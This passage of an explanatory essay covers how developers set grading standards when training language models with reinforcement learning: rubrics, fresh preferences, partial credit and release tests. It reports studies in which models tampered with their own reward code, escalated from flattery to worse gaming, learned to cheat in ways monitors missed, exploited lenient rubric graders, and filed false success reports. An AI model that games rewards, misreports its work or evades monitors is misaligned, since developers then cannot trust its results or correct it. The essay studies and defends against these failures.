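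Training on the early tasks made the model more likely to game the later ones. After training it on the whole sequence, the researchers gave it access to the code that computed its own reward, which it had not had in training. It tampered with the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

The sequence was artificial, and the researchers deliberately rewarded each fault. An honest half-finished proof is not such a fault, so the result does not show that giving credit for one would lead to tampering. The danger is greater when a grader accepts flattery or a false report of success as a temporary step towards good work. The model may keep the habit after the grader stops accepting it and extend it to new situations.

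Punishing the fault later does not reliably fix it. Hu and colleagues explain that penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, because undetected cheating still earns full reward. Their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also removed some forms of cheating that the monitors could not detect, while the models still learned the intended task.

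## Choosing the target of human feedback for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, publish a good deal about how they want their models to behave, but much less about how graders judge answers during training. The best-documented grader instructions are several years old. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the instructions for InstructGPT. OpenAI asked graders to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and in borderline cases to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta's graders wrote a prompt, read two answers and marked which was better and by how much. In the published instructions, neither company asked graders to consider what the model might later learn to do.

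Models now do part of the grading. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI's model compares its own answers in pairs against written criteria, including rules against opening with praise and against explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot keeps updating the grading model on tasks with checkable answers.

### Comparisons and written ideals

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier idea that treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Someone who compares two answers chooses from those two, so the comparison shows only which one they prefer. Someone who writes a demonstration chooses from everything they could have written, so it shows what they consider ideal, or at least the best they can manage.

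Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt, all of them poor, and a grader compares every pair. An answer that beats five of the other seven has a win rate of 5/7, or 0.71. The eight win rates always average 0.5, because each win is another answer's loss, so this answer gets +0.21 after GRPO subtracts the average. If the model later writes eight excellent answers, the one that beats five others also gets +0.21. Comparing a model's own fresh answers, or *on-policy samples*, therefore judges each answer against the model's current level, however demanding the grader is. These comparisons always give the model a direction for improvement, but they don't measure whether the model is good enough.

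Published principles for frontier models differ in how far they aim beyond current behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the behaviour that the company trains its models towards, and acknowledges that production models do not yet fully match it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually writes the Spec "around 0-3 months ahead of the present". Much of the Spec is therefore closer to a reachable standard than to a distant ideal, and the people who forecast the models' progress know the training plans. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is more openly an ideal, which Anthropic hopes will help models to "embody the best in humanity".

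OpenAI stresses that the Spec is not a full account of its training. Neither company's document includes the forms that graders fill in, the share of grades that come from people, or the level of model capability that graders should assume. That level would settle whether graders apply the ideal, the current or the reachable standard to unfinished work.

### Fresh and old preferences

Preference data goes out of date as a model improves. In the three-act example, a learner that nearly always picks the poor act produces hardly any comparisons between the middle and top acts. A reward model trained on the learner's early attempts can learn that the middle act beats the poor one, but it has little evidence for choosing between the middle and top acts, which will matter later. Meta's Llama 2 team warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the language model's answers change,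 and collected new comparisons on its latest models before each round of training.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on fresh preferences with models trained on a fixed set of older ones. For the fresh preferences, the current model wrote two answers at each step and a large language model picked the better one. Human raters preferred the models trained on fresh preferences about 66% of the time, averaged over three training methods.

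It is less clear why training on fresh samples works better than training on old answers. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested several explanations and found that neither the range nor the quality of the old answers convincingly accounted for the gap. Models trained on old data became better at telling good answers from bad ones, but worse at writing good ones. This suggests that fresh samples help because they correct what the model itself writes, not just because they contain better examples.

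### Fixed and evolving rubrics

A rubric can keep the standard of ideal behaviour fixed while the model changes, which is useful until the model starts exploiting what the rubric left out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. If the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, an answer that does so still gets full marks when it is padded with irrelevant chemistry.

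Training began with human-written criteria describing an ideal answer. As it progressed, a separate model compared eight fresh answers with eight from an earlier version of the learner, listed the differences and turned them into extra criteria. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the win rate rose from 46.4% with the fixed criteria to 55.0% with the extra ones. After adjustment for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the gain seems to have come from longer answers. The unadjusted win rate was similar whether the earlier answers came from the previous training step (55.0%) or from the model before any training (54.0%).

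In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a model that searches the web and writes research reports. They kept an initial set of criteria based on a web search and added new ones based on the model's latest reports. Some of the additions were negative, such as a penalty for copying sources word for word to improve citation scores. They dropped any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same, since it could not affect training, and kept those with the widest spread of scores. Without the evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training went on.

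*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, a method that switches to improving the rubrics when too many groups of answers have high, nearly equal scores. When the researchers instead alternated between training the model and training its rubric-writing on a fixed schedule, 27% to 32% of answer groups had identical scores for most of training, and 44% did by the end.

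In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write short stories by adding ready-made grading criteria one at a time. A frozen copy of the starting model compared the learner's stories in pairs on each criterion, and the newest criterion counted for half the grade. They added a criterion every 100 steps because a model trained on a single criterion kept improving on it after 100 steps while its stories got worse overall. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The order of the criteria mattered little, and two of three random orders beat the planned one on an automatic test. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing the target before the model exploits it, not from ordering the criteria from easy to hard.

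None of these methods lowers a standard that the model can't meet. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the reachable standard. Its method, CoCA, applies Vygotsky's test of what a child can do with help to a language model. The model answers each question four times without seeing the rubric and four times with it. If every answer meets a criterion, another model makes the criterion stricter. If no answer meets it even with the rubric in view, CoCA relaxes the criterion to accept partial progress. If the model succeeds only with the rubric in view, the criterion stays the same and training helps the model meet it unaided.

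The table compares fixed and changing criteria. The researchers used different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Measure | Fixed criteria | Changing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Average of eight benchmarks | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Motwani and colleagues | Win rate over the starting model, stories compared in pairs | 69.6 | 73.9 |
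| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | 64.0 | 66.4 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and they come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. CoCA's gain also includes the effect of its other training steps. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the difficulty of the criteria, the score rose by 4.4 points on one medical benchmark and fell by 1.2 on another. That comparison introduced relaxing and tightening together, so we can't tell from it whether relaxing the hard criteria helped. Eight failures are also weak evidence that a criterion is out of reach. A model that meets a criterion 10% of the time, with or without the rubric, still has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts.

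There is some evidence that models can learn to meet hard criteria even if the criteria are not relaxed. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) draws on the statistics examiners use to estimate a question's difficulty. Its method beat ordinary training by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands, including on criteria that the starting model met less than a quarter of the time.

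Rubric revisions also lag behind the model because, as *RubricArmor* (2026) points out, they respond only to behaviour it has already produced. Repeated revision can also slowly change the goal. To guard against this, *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the original requirements and uses the model's errors to revise how graders check them.

### When the model exceeds its grader

A grader who underestimates a model may steer it away from work it could do well. Suppose a grader must choose between a plan to rewrite a program and a plan to patch it, with the same payoffs as the top and middle acts in the follow-up example. A grader who remembers last year's model and expects the rewrite to fail will pick the patch, even if the model would now succeed at the rewrite 80% of the time and the rewrite is the better choice. The driving study suggests that people take a learner's apparent ability into account,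 so graders of a fast-improving model need recent examples of its work.

The other problem is that the grader may not recognise good work, though a weaker grader can still be useful. Motwani and colleagues' model overtook the frozen copy that graded it and kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter grader. When Shao and colleagues replaced their OpenAI graders with the model they had started from, the gain after 1,000 steps fell only from 5.7 points to 4.4. These graders had advantages that the learner lacked, such as several answers to compare or criteria written using search results.

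*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) is less encouraging about preferences. OpenAI researchers trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones. On standard language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, close to GPT-3.5's performance. When the task was to predict which answer people prefer, simple training on the weak model's labels closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance with correct labels.

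A grader's errors also do more harm as the model learns to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked the criteria that a grader had newly credited a model with meeting. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in medical training and 65% later. With a more accurate grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the errors, the grader gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

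Better grading did not fix gaps in the rubric. Even with the accurate grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Assistance from a model can help people find faults they would otherwise miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

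Another approach is to have two models argue. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people about stories they could not read, while two models that had the text defended opposite answers. People were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. This is strong evidence that debate helps with questions a quotation can settle, but weaker evidence that it helps with software, where there may be no single passage that proves a design is sound. Critiques and debates help a grader judge the work at hand, but not predict what the model could do after more training.

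### Skills and limits

Partial credit makes sense for a skill because the model may complete the full task too rarely for feedback to reward it. Telling a user that a test failed, or leaving a forbidden file alone, doesn't need partial credit because the ideal behaviour is already within reach. For example, a model that has just read the test results can nearly always report them correctly.

Partial credit can also reward a model for lying if its answer does well on other criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria and one of them is a truthful report. An answer that lies about a failed test but meets the other nine scores 0.9. An honest answer that meets six of the others scores 0.7, so training favours the lie. Giving no credit to any answer without a truthful report removes this incentive. Denison and colleagues also found in an experiment that rewarding small faults such as flattery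 made worse ones more likely, which is a further reason not to accept a slightly dishonest answer as a step towards an honest one.

The best argument for partial credit here is that a model may break a limit in every attempt. If all eight attempts contain a false claim and score 0, GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from. Scoring an answer that hides one failure above an answer that hides five would at least favour the lesser fault. But a developer can also create a difference with easier tasks, examples of honest reports or an explicit option to stop, none of which rewards a false claim.

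Respecting some limits is partly a skill. An agent told to "clean up the project" may not know whether that permits deleting old data. It can learn to recognise unclear permission through graded practice. A grader could reasonably give some credit for asking a clumsy question before acting, but should give none for deleting the data after being explicitly told not to.

OpenAI makes a related distinction between hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. Its hard rules mostly concern serious harm, breaking the law and undermining the order of authority among instructions. Truthfulness is a default, though only an explicit instruction can override it. A developer can't use this division alone to decide where to give partial credit, because it depends on who may change a behaviour, not on whether a model can already produce it.

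### The training signal and the release test

A relative or relaxed standard in training doesn't harm the final goal if developers test the model against a fixed standard. The rubric experiments already do this. Rezaei and colleagues tested their models on the original human-written criteria, without those added in training. Zhang and colleagues relaxed criteria during training but measured progress on separate benchmarks.

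Written principles can also serve as a test. OpenAI has published a small set of scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and uses it to find where its models depart from the Spec. However, the Spec changes, and OpenAI notes that a small part of its models' measured improvement comes from testing older models against newer policies. Comparing models fairly therefore requires a fixed version of the Spec. A poor result does not show which standard works best in training, since a model can fail a strict test whether its training was graded strictly or leniently.

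The two standards can interfere with each other if developers train directly on the release test, because the model may learn the test's particular cases and a pass would then be little evidence of how it handles new ones. When a model fails the release test, developers should look for the cause and build new training tasks around it, while keeping the test cases out of training.

### A coding agent that completes 5% of long tasks

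Suppose an agent completes 5% of programming tasks that take an engineer a full day. The developer first needs to know how the successes are spread across tasks. If the agent always completes the same one task in twenty and always fails the rest, every group of attempts at a task will be all successes or all failures, and the agent will learn nothing from right-or-wrong grading. If it completes each task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

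The developer should check the tasks that always fail, because many may be faulty, as Cog-DRIFT found in mathematics. Long tasks with occasional successes are worth keeping. For the rest, the developer can start with shorter versions. If a task has four equally difficult, independent stages, a 5% success rate means the agent passes each stage about 47% of the time. It would then complete two stages in a row 22% of the time, and a group of eight attempts at this two-stage task would include both successes and failures 87% of the time. Motwani and colleagues propose lengthening tasks stage by stage and adding criteria for each new stage, but they have not tested this. The star-shaped puzzles showed that an easy task helps only if it exercises the skill the hard one needs. If the agent gets better at two-stage tasks while its success on full tasks stays at 5%, the short tasks are probably teaching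 the wrong thing.

Tests can check whether the program works, but people may still have to judge whether it is readable and easy to maintain. They should compare fresh attempts by the current agent at the same task, since old comparisons go out of date. Where possible, they should see finished code with its test results, and a critique from another model. If they have to judge a plan, they also need to know how often this agent completes plans like it. Win rates within a group of attempts always average 50%, so the developer has to measure progress against a frozen earlier version. If graders increasingly prefer the new agent but its code passes no more hidden tests, they are probably rewarding appearance.

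About two thirds of the groups of eight contain no success, so partial credit would give the agent something to learn from in them. The developer might give 0.1 for each completed stage and 1 for the whole task. An attempt that gets through three stages then scores 0.3, and no failed attempt can outscore a finished one. Each stage needs a check that is hard to fake, and each written criterion should contain only one requirement, because graders often accept an answer that meets only one of two. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family. A widening gap between the two scores is an early sign that the model may be learning to raise its training score without giving better answers.

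An agent that fails and says so should keep the credit for the stages it completed. Trying to finish and honestly reporting failure then scores at least as well as giving up at the start. A false report of success should forfeit all credit and may also carry a penalty. The table shows how often the developer must detect false reports for honest reporting to have the higher expected score, assuming an undetected false report scores 1.

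| Honest report after three stages | Detected false report | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0 | Above 70% |
| 0 | −1 | Above 50% |
| 0.3 | −1 | Above 35% |

With all-or-nothing grading and no penalty for false reports, an honest report can at best earn the same reward as a false one. Combining partial credit with a penalty lowers the detection rate needed to favour honesty to a level that a decent monitor might achieve. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could stop and ask for human help, which supports giving the agent an honest way out, though that experiment did not involve training. The penalty can also teach the agent to hide its false reports better. The developer should therefore have people examine a random sample of attempts, including ones the monitor did not flag. If the monitor catches fewer false reports while the random sample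 contains as many as before, the agent is learning to evade the monitor.

The final evaluation should use full-length tasks that were not used in training, with hidden tests and no partial credit. The required success rate depends on how the agent will be used. A rate of 60% may be fine for an agent whose work an engineer reviews, but not for one that changes a live system unsupervised. False reports and unauthorised acts should have separate limits, so that a high success rate cannot compensate for exceeding them.

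Detecting rare faults requires large tests. If the agent reports honestly in all of 300 failed tasks, its true rate of false reports could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks would need about 750 tasks to produce 300 failures, and about 7,500 to lower that upper bound to 0.1%. Even a large test covers only the situations its designers thought of. If the agent passes and false reports then turn up in real use, the developer should treat the test as inadequate and withdraw the permissions granted on the basis of that test.
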